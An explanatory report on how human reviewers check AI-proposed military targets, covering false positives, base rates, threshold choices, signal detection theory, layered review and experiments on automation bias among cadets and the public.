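# Wrongful strikes and missed targets: the trade-off in human verification of AI-proposed military targets

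## What does a person check when software proposes a target?

An AI decision support system is software that sorts large amounts of data and proposes choices to people, who take the final decision. Armed forces can use such systems for supply, forecasting and war games, and also to find targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, explains in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that the data used to find targets may include satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts or mobile phone signals. The system proposes that a certain building or person is a military target, and someone then accepts or rejects the proposal. Verification means the steps people take before an attack to confirm that the proposed target is lawful.

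The best-known systems that propose targets are Maven, which the US military uses, and Lavender, which Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza. In public demonstrations of Maven by its maker, Palantir, yellow boxes mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another tool proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as CNN's Sean Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how much the person deciding has looked at.

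### The difference from an autonomous weapon

Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on (as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. These differ from decision support systems because they attack unless someone intervenes, whereas a decision support system requires someone to approve an attack before it happens.

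Software also selects the target when people have only described it in advance. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, gives the example of the Harpy, a weapon that circles over an area in search of radar signals. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load a library of radar signatures. The weapon dives when a signal matches the library, but no person has picked out that particular radar. Sari argues that a decision about a category, such as mobile rocket launchers, does not settle whether the object under the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Under a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a system can likewise count as autonomous even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

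*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes two ways that misidentifying a civilian can lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

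The reviewer is therefore a barrier, though perhaps a weak one. Blanchard and Bruun note that software that ranks targets also influences which ones its user sees and focuses on. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) disputes the common assumption that such tools add to human judgement without influencing it. Some equipment can also engage targets with or without a human decision. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator.

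### From a class of people to one person

Mistakes at several points can make a civilian a target. Renato Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates those points into stages, which a fictional case helps illustrate. In Airwars' interactive story *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an army is monitoring a town in enemy territory. A phone enters a disused community centre that the army is watching. The phone's owner sends a text, software translates it, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency procedure. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo.

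Before anyone can ask whether Christo is a target, someone must decide which classes of people or objects the army may lawfully attack, a step Wolf calls legal qualification. Here the class is members of the opposing army, which is uncontroversial. But a class can be drawn too widely. Suppose commanders declared all employees of a technology company to be targets because the company supplies the enemy with software. They are on the face of it civilians, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, although they can lose their protection through certain activities. A bookkeeper at the firm would then be on the list through a legal mistake, however accurate the targeting software. Wolf finds few concrete signs that states intend to use AI at this stage, so the mistake would be a human one. A later reviewer would have trouble catching it, because someone who checks only whether she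 works there will get a correct answer and approve the attack.

Classification decides whether an individual belongs to the class of targets. The army in the story gives residents a risk score from 1 to 10 and treats everyone at or above a threshold of seven as a member of the opposing army, and therefore as a target. Christo scores seven. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him near one of its major bases three times. Software has also flagged two of his Facebook posts as possible support for that army. A schoolteacher with a brother at that base could have much the same friends, make the same calls and pass the same cameras.

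Then somebody has to find the man and be sure he is the right one. Wolf points out that in established procedures, soldiers usually have to answer only one question. They do not need the name of a man in enemy uniform, and they do not need to classify a particular man again if their command has already judged him a lawful target. Software that classifies people from records, without knowing where they are, makes it necessary both to classify and to identify them, and each step brings its own errors. If the army follows Christo's phone and his cousin has borrowed it, the army finds the cousin. The drone in the story films four people loading crates, and its software judges from their size and gait that they are males of military age, but that does not establish that any of them is Christo. Buildings can be misidentified too. During the Kosovo war, NATO struck the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade,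 which its planners had mistaken for a different building.

Human approval is the last barrier against error. In Wolf's scheme, a person confirms or rejects the software's classification and can catch further errors when the software reports that it has found the target. The analyst reviewing Christo's case has three minutes. The analyst does not speak the regional dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the machine translation goes unchecked. After reading part of the evidence, the analyst skips the rest and confirms the score. If Christo were the schoolteacher, the analyst would have passed the software's error on to the army.

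GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the reporter Katrina Manson's account of a real army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This second-hand account of one man cannot show how common the behaviour is, but it fits what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The ICRC warns that the bias is particularly strong under stress, and that a person who attacks solely on the basis of the software's output is in effect a "rubber stamp".

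### Why the software looks at phones and friends

Belonging to the opposing army would make Christo a lawful target, and his friends and journeys are only evidence that he belongs to it. Wolf distinguishes the features that decide a person's legal status from proxy features, which are observable signs that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make a person one. Suppose an army may attack certain people because they are transporting munitions for an armed group. Software that could detect the transport itself would identify the legal ground for the attack, while software that analyses call records relies on a proxy.

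Armies relied on proxies to identify targets long before they had software. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is only a sign of that membership. Wolf thinks that in a war between regular armies that enforce the wearing of uniforms, exceptions are rare enough to practically ignore. But many armed groups do not wear uniforms, and their members may mix with civilians so that no sign reliably identifies them. An army that wants to classify them from data then has to combine weaker signs. Media reports about Gaza mention being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. People fleeing bombing also change addresses often, so this last sign is very weak evidence on its own.

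Wolf uses made-up numbers to show how weak signs can combine. In the example, ten signs are each only weakly linked to membership of an armed group, but a person who shows all ten might have a 90% probability of being a member. With nine signs, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. Some signs lower the probability. If a person shows nine incriminating signs but is a woman, and the group has almost no women, the probability might fall to 0.1%.

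Even among people who show all ten signs, the strongest combination in this example, one in ten is not a member. The software has correctly found someone with all ten signs, so the error comes from the signs themselves. A program can also malfunction and flag someone who shows none of the signs, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

The signs themselves can also be wrong. Software of this kind learns them from data about known fighters. Wolf imagines training data in which the fighters come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. The software may then learn ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and if the army uses it in a region where the civilians belong to the first group, it will tend to flag them.

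### Two ways to check a proposal

The reviewer can recheck the evidence that the software used. A reviewer could in principle retrace the whole calculation, but Wolf considers that unrealistic with so many signs and so little time. The reviewer can still do a plausibility test, which means looking at the proposed target and some of the data behind it and judging whether it looks right. Christo's analyst might notice that the six calls all went to one number and lasted a few seconds, or doubt that a Facebook post means what the translation suggests. How well this works probably depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the software is.

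A plausibility test cannot catch a hidden error in the data, because the reviewer and the software rely on the same data. If the software used a fluent but mistaken translation, an analyst who reads that translation has no reason to doubt it. Accurate data can also lead both to the wrong conclusion, as with the schoolteacher, whose calls and journeys are all real.

The alternative is to test the proposal against evidence that the software did not use. Wolf's example is that reviewers of Lavender's proposals reportedly checked that the person was male. The armed groups had no known female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This test is weak because it leaves every male civilian on the list. In Christo's case, a stronger test might be to ask an informant whether he serves in the opposing army, or to keep the drone overhead until someone opens a crate. Either result could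 contradict the score, because it would not come from the phone records and social media posts behind the score.

However, someone must collect and judge the additional evidence, and the reviewer can wrongly approve or wrongly reject a target. For example, the informant may not know about a man who joined last month. Wolf expects any additional test to take time and to lead reviewers to reject some people who are fighters.

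### Naming the errors

A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that a person or software wrongly treats as a military target. A false negative is a real military target that the software misses or the reviewer rejects. The detection rate is the fraction of the software's false positives that the reviewer catches. The wrongful rejection rate is the fraction of correctly proposed targets that the reviewer rejects.

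Suppose software proposes 100 people, of whom 80 are fighters and 20 are civilians. A reviewer who rejects 15 of the 20 civilians has a detection rate of 75%. If the reviewer also rejects 8 of the 80 fighters, the wrongful rejection rate is 10%.

Judging a reviewer requires both the detection rate and the wrongful rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects every proposal has a perfect detection rate and never approves an attack on a civilian, but also never approves one on a fighter. Accepting every proposal brings the wrongful rejection rate to zero but catches no mistakes. A useful reviewer rejects proposals to attack civilians at a higher rate than proposals to attack fighters, and how much higher depends on the evidence, the time available and the reviewer.

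Review can also only remove names from the list. A fighter who shows too few signs to reach the software's threshold never appears on the reviewer's screen, so even a careful reviewer cannot catch the omission. Stricter review can therefore only increase the number of missed targets.

This is why armies do not check every target as thoroughly as they can. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people responsible for an attack must take every "feasible" step to verify the target, which is less than every possible step. To judge an additional check, one would want to know how many civilians it would save, how much time and staff it would take, how many targets would be missed because of it, and whether the law requires it given those burdens.

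## How does a stricter check trade wrongful strikes for missed targets?

A reviewer who rejects more proposals will usually spare more civilians and lose more real targets. The number of targets lost for each civilian spared depends on the reviewer's ability and on how many of the proposals were wrong. If nearly all the proposals are right, a suspicious reviewer will mostly reject real targets. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

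### Two ways to count the same mistakes

Software that sorts people into targets and non-targets can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable machines, gives the example of an alarm system that judges 100 events, 40 of which are real threats. Here the same numbers describe a program that sorts 40 fighters and 60 civilians.

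| | Fighters (40) | Civilians (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes the person | 32 correct proposals | 24 false positives |
| Software does not propose the person | 8 false negatives | 36 correct omissions |

The program flags 24 of the 60 civilians, so a civilian's risk of being flagged is 40%. It makes 56 proposals, including those 24, so 43% of its proposals are wrong. A reviewer needs the 43% figure because it is the probability that the next name on the screen belongs to a civilian.

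The two percentages are close only because fighters are almost as common as civilians in this example. If there were 6,000 civilians and the program were as good as before, it would still find 32 of the 40 fighters and flag 40% of the civilians. But that 40% would be 2,400 people, so almost 99% of the proposals would be wrong. Statisticians call the proportion of real targets in the population the base rate.

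### Why accurate software can be wrong most of the time

Many people overlook base rates, including professionals who depend on them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. In the example, 1% of the women screened have cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without it. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, but physicians have mistakenly put that share at 80%.

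The people an army or intelligence agency is looking for may be much rarer than that. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from their phone records, according to slides published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). Its analysts had the records of seven known couriers and wanted to search about 55 million phone numbers seen in Pakistan for other people who travelled and used their phones in similar ways. When set so that it missed half of the couriers in a test, one version of the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones.

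The slides call such false alarm rates "very low", but 0.18% of 55 million phones is about 99,000, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out. If there had been 1,000 couriers, the software would have found 500, and more than 99% of the phones it flagged would have belonged to other people. Additional training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%, while the software still missed half of the couriers. That rate would still have produced about 4,400 false alarms, so with 500 couriers found, about 90% of the flagged phones would have belonged to other people.

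These rates are unreliable because they rest on so few known couriers. Jim Treinen of the security firm ProtectWise said in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that such a small set of examples risked making the results look too good. The findings are labelled preliminary in the slides, which do not show that anyone was attacked because of a score. The slides do include a possible example of a false positive. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that the NSA linked to a man working for Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants may move around much as a courier does.

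Even when a system requires many suspicious signs at once, most of the people it flags can be innocent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that monitors 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing, and flags anyone who shows at least 15. An innocent person would almost never show 15 particular signs chosen in advance, but the system counts any 15, and an innocent person shows five on average. The probability of an innocent person showing 15 or more is about 0.0226%, which gives about 226 false positives in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also contained 100 fighters and the system flagged all of them, more than two thirds of the people flagged would be innocent.

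That calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but real signs often are not. Someone who lives near a military base will pass the same cameras and connect to the same phone masts as the soldiers, so several matches may reflect only the fact that the person lives nearby. Pollanen shows that correlated signs provide only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent ones, so a long list of matches can be weaker evidence than it looks.

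An army can raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. If it looks only at people whom a drone has filmed entering a weapons store, fighters will be much more common among them than in the whole city. But it will never consider the fighters who stay away from the store.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the software's threshold reduces false positives but makes it miss more targets. In an example from Wolf, people who fully match a profile have a 99% probability of being targets, but only half of all targets fully match it. If the army attacks only full matches, one in 100 of the people it attacks is not a target, and it misses half the targets.

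Suppose the armed group has 2,000 members. Then 1,000 of them match the profile fully, and so do about 10 civilians. Wolf considers lowering the threshold so that people who show 90% of the signs also count as targets. He gives no figures for the effect, so suppose it adds 600 members and 150 civilians. The army now finds 1,600 of the 2,000 members, and the share of proposed targets who are civilians rises from about 1% to about 9%.

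A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the 750 people whom the change added. Of these, 150 are civilians, or one in five. The overall figure of 9%, which a commander might find tolerable, is lower only because it includes the full matches, which the army would have proposed anyway.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Lowering it in this example gains four fighters for each additional civilian flagged. A commander who considers flagging a civilian as bad as missing ten fighters should not lower it. If one false positive is as bad as *k* false negatives, it makes sense to propose only people whose probability of being a target is above *k*/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 10 that is about 91%, and people in the added group have only an 80% probability. This rule is a simple case of the principle in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in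 Intelligent Systems* (2023) that the best cut-off depends on how good or bad each outcome is.

Statistics cannot determine *k*. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a set of recommendations for US national security agencies, describes the choice of a threshold as a value judgement. It recommends that agencies document which error rates they accept and why. Otherwise an engineer may set the threshold by leaving a default in place, and the commander may never learn that there was a choice.

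### Ability and caution

Human reviewers have thresholds too, but these can't be observed directly. Two reviewers may reject different numbers of proposals because one is better at recognising mistakes or because one is more suspicious. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these explanations, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI.

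The theory treats the reviewer's impression of each case as a point on a scale from weak to strong evidence. Real targets tend to give stronger impressions than civilians, but the two groups overlap, so a civilian whose phone records happen to look suspicious may seem more like a target than a careful fighter does. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion, written *c*, is how strong the evidence must be for the reviewer to approve a target. A reviewer who raises the criterion rejects more civilians but also more real targets. Higher sensitivity makes it possible to reduce both wrongful approvals and missed targets.

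Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. Let *H* be the fraction of real targets that the reviewer approves and *F* the fraction of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves. Then:

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

The function Z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A negative *c* means the reviewer leans towards approval, and a positive *c* towards rejection.

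A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a wrongful rejection rate of 5% approves 95% of the real targets and 40% of the wrong proposals, which gives a *d′* of about 1.9 and a *c* of about −0.7. Suppose a superior tells the reviewer to be stricter, and *c* rises to zero while *d′*, the reviewer's ability to tell civilians from fighters, stays the same. The detection rate rises to about 83%, but the wrongful rejection rate rises to about 17%.

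The design of the software can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people who worked alone; their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the design. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

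Word puzzles are very different from targeting, and these participants were already cautious. But if our neutral reviewer shifted by 0.34, the detection rate would fall from about 83% to about 73%, and the wrongful rejection rate from about 17% to 10%. The theory doesn't establish how often reviewers actually catch software errors, which has to be measured.

Leaning towards approval can be reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* concludes that a person should be more willing to accept something as a signal when a classifier has flagged it, because the flag is evidence. How much more willing depends on the software. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the human and can harm them when it is less accurate. The right setting also depends on how bad the person considers each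 error. If 90% of proposals are right, the neutral setting suits someone who considers one wrongful approval as bad as nine missed targets. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad should lean well towards approval.

### One thousand proposals

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a wrongful rejection rate of 5% rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. Compared with approving everything, the review prevents 60 wrongful approvals and loses 45 real targets, or 0.75 real targets for each wrongful approval prevented.

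The commander then adds a second reviewer, who checks everything the first one approved. Assume that this reviewer has the same rates and makes mistakes independently of the first. Only 40 wrong proposals remain, and the second reviewer catches 24 of them. But 855 right ones also remain, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, or about 43. The second review therefore loses about 1.8 targets for each error it averts, even though the second reviewer is as good as the first. The number of targets lost per error averted rises further with each additional reviewer.

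| Reviewer | Wrong proposals averted | Real targets lost | Targets lost per error averted | Share of wrong proposals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 4.5% |
| Second | 24 | 43 | 1.8 | 1.9% |
| Third | 10 | 41 | 4.2 | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 4 | 39 | 10 | 0.3% |

Each reviewer removes most of the remaining errors and only a few of the real targets, so the next reviewer has far fewer errors to catch but almost as many real targets to reject by mistake. With these rates, the number of real targets lost per error averted grows about 2.4 times with each added reviewer.

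Better software has the same effect. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, even the first reviewer prevents just 6 wrongful approvals and loses about 50 real targets, or about 8 for each error prevented. Improving the software therefore weakens the military case for checking its output, even though each remaining false positive is just as terrible for the person it concerns.

The general formula needs three quantities. If *w* is the share of wrong proposals, *d* the detection rate and *r* the wrongful rejection rate, then:

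targets lost per error averted = [(1 − *w*) / *w*] × (*r* / *d*)

The first factor is the number of right proposals for each wrong one. The second is the share of real targets the reviewer wrongly rejects, divided by the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches. With 900 right and 100 wrong proposals, the formula gives 9 × (0.05 / 0.60) = 0.75. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the first factor is 99 and the result is 8.25. To get back to 0.75 while still catching 60% of wrong proposals, the reviewer would have to wrongly reject fewer than one real target in 200.

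Wolf makes a similar point about precautions other than review. He imagines a more complex profile that would halve the number of errors but take longer to compute. In every 1,000 proposals, this profile would prevent 100 errors if two in ten proposals were wrong, but only five if one in 100 were wrong, and the delay may be just as long. He therefore thinks an army should first establish how often its software is wrong. Without that figure, a commander cannot know whether another check would mean missing less than one target per error averted or more than eight.

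The ratio doesn't account for the reviewers' time or for how much the consequences of each error vary. A wrongful approval does not always lead to a strike, but a strike on one misidentified person may kill a whole family. A target lost in review may turn up again the next day with better evidence, or may fire a rocket that evening. The ratio can help judge whether a check is worthwhile, but whether the law requires the check is a separate question.

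### When reviewers share evidence

In the example, adding a second reviewer averts about as many wrongful approvals as making the first reviewer stricter, but loses little more than half as many real targets. Together, the two reviewers avert 84 wrongful approvals and lose about 88 real targets. Making the first reviewer stricter, by raising *c* to zero, would avert about 83 and lose about 154. The second reviewer loses fewer targets because a second opinion adds information, whereas a stricter reviewer only applies a higher standard to the same information.

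This advantage depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 wrong proposals rest on a fluent mistranslation that no reader could recognise as wrong. The first reviewer catches 60 of the other 70, so the detection rate is still 60%. As before, 40 wrong proposals reach the second reviewer, but 30 of them are now undetectable, and the second reviewer catches about 9 of the other 10. If this reviewer's wrongful rejections are still independent, the second review again loses about 43 real targets, so the number of real targets lost per error averted rises from 1.8 to about 5.

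A third reviewer could find at most one or two more errors, and no number of reviewers would catch the 30 caused by the mistranslation. A record showing that four analysts had approved a strike would look reassuring, but in these cases all four would have relied on the same piece of evidence.

Reviewers who share evidence may also reject the same real targets. In the extreme case, the second reviewer copies every judgement of the first, so the second review takes up staff time but prevents no further wrongful strikes and loses no further real targets. If the second reviewer rejects few proposed targets, the first reviewer may have left few errors, or both reviewers may be missing the same ones.

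New evidence can reduce both kinds of error. A reviewer who watches drone footage instead of rereading phone records might catch 80% of mistaken proposals and wrongly reject only 2% of real targets. Checking all 1,000 proposals, this reviewer would avert 80 wrongful approvals and lose 18 real targets, compared with 60 and 45 for the original reviewer. If the footage is independent of the phone records, adding this reviewer as a second check after the original one would avert 32 more wrongful approvals and lose about 17 more real targets. That is roughly 0.5 real targets lost per error averted, so the ratio would fall at the second check instead of rising.

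The trade-off also depends on how reviewers' opinions are combined. So far, a single rejection has been enough to remove a target, so each additional reviewer adds another chance of losing a real one. Suppose instead that three independent reviewers, who each reject 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones, examine every proposal and the majority decides. Together they would reject about 65% of the wrong proposals and only about 0.7% of the right ones. On the original 1,000 proposals, that averts about 65 wrongful approvals and loses about 7 real targets. Majority rule protects civilians far less than giving each of the three a veto, which would avert about 94 wrongful approvals. Compared with a single reviewer, it protects civilians slightly better and loses far fewer real targets.

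However, three reviewers need about three times as many working hours as one, and a drone that is watching one building cannot watch another.

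## How many of the software's errors do human reviewers catch?

The worked example assumed a reviewer who caught 60% of the wrong proposals and rejected 5% of the right ones. Experiments do not yet provide real figures. Researchers have mostly measured how often people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them, which is neither a detection rate nor a wrongful rejection rate.

### Too much trust and too little

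Automation bias lowers a reviewer's detection rate. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, preferring one's own judgement to a machine's despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. If the machine proposes targets, an averse reviewer rejects more false positives but also more real targets, much like a reviewer with a higher criterion in signal detection theory.

Accepting a system's wrong output and rejecting its correct output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed. Three people died, partly because the established practice was to rely on the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified Iran Air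 Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress and shot the plane down. Distrusting a system therefore protects civilians only when the system has wrongly identified them as targets.

Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst whose software has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to check the next proposal closely. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer who has come to trust the software catches 30% of them instead of 60%. The reviewer then prevents 3 wrongful approvals instead of 6. If the reviewer still rejects 5% of the correct proposals, about 16 real targets are lost for each error prevented,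 instead of about 8.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from a May 2025 test by Kahn and colleagues of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

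After each answer, a supposed team member gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice and the first answer was final.

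For comparison, the researchers selected 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
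| The same, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often as the public did. This matched one of two rival predictions by Kahn and colleagues, that training would make cadets less prone to automation bias. The other was that cadets would be more prone to it, because officers are under pressure to decide quickly and many lack the technical knowledge to see where AI goes wrong.

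People switched about as often when the advice came from an AI as when it came from a human. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, and the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures come from a second set of switching rates, which is lower than the first, at 6.5% overall for cadets and 11.6% for the public. Kahn and colleagues don't explain why the two sets differ.

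The description of the adviser mattered more to the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. But the researchers randomised the label and the accuracy of the advice separately. A reassuring label on bad software might have the same effect on an analyst.

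A third prediction was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, but the two groups were almost equal, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Both figures are questionable. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was correct in half of them, the researchers counted 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89%, as rejections of correct advice. Yet people who got 77% of the practice rounds right would often have had the correct answer before seeing the advice. The researchers probably counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed counted as rejecting the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

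The same definition leaves out some of the errors that got through. A cadet who started with the wrong answer and kept it when the AI agreed did not count as biased, because the cadet had not switched. If cadets started with the right answer 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, then in 100 rounds with wrong AI advice they would start with 77 right answers and give up about 8, leaving 69. Members of the public would start with 52, give up 18 and end with 34. These estimates of right answers are probably too high, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

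The experiment gives neither a detection rate nor a wrongful rejection rate, because the published results combine false positives, where the AI calls a friendly aircraft an enemy, with the reverse mistake. It does suggest that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They answered in 2025, when chatbots were commonplace, and the public answered in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. None of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI is a doubtful explanation. Military training might account for the gap, or the cadets may have taken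 the test more seriously.

### A little knowledge of AI

The comparison group came from a much larger survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft test to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When told that the adviser had been extensively tested, they switched most often if the advice came from a human analyst, but when told that it was still being tested, they switched more often if the advice came from an AI.

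Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit that pattern. The estimated probability of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and the statistical models account for very little of the variation in who switched.

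The survey's main measure counts a switch the same way whether someone corrects a mistake on good advice or abandons a correct answer on bad advice, so it gives neither of the two rates needed to judge a reviewer. A further analysis separated the two kinds of switch for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches made on an algorithm's advice were corrections, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background.

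The researchers had defended using members of the public partly because they thought military staff would probably perform no differently on such a simple task. Two of them later published the West Point results, which cast doubt on that.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Most people stuck to their first answer in the aircraft test, but most deferred to the AI in two simulated drone missions. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two thirds of a second. Each photograph carried a symbol, either a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

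A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's judgement. It had introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed at random in half of the twelve trials, regardless of who was right. The participant could keep or reverse the judgement, and then decided whether to fire a missile. Before starting, participants had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation a drone strike can cause.

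| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with people, their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first study and 24 in the second. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so the loss over all twelve trials was probably about half as large.

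The machine's appearance made little difference to how often people deferred to it. In the laboratory, students deferred about as often to a life-sized robot in the room as to the same robot on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their judgements in response to a talking humanoid and 65.1% in response to a plain machine that displayed its responses in a text box. People who thought the robot was intelligent or were unsure of their first answer deferred more often, which suggests that they saw the robot as a competent second opinion and were not simply being polite.

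Participants were more willing to reverse a judgement of "enemy" than one of "civilian". In the statistical models, the odds of reversing were about 1.6 times as high for "enemy" judgements in both studies, and more than twice as high when it came to firing the missile. The instructions had warned that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants had no obvious reason to think that holding fire was the safe choice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

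If the same is true of analysts, it helps civilians, because an analyst would be harder to persuade to strike someone they believe is a civilian than to spare someone they believe is a combatant. But the analyst could still be persuaded to strike, and the asymmetry depends on the analyst having formed a view before seeing the software's assessment, which usually comes first when software proposes the target.

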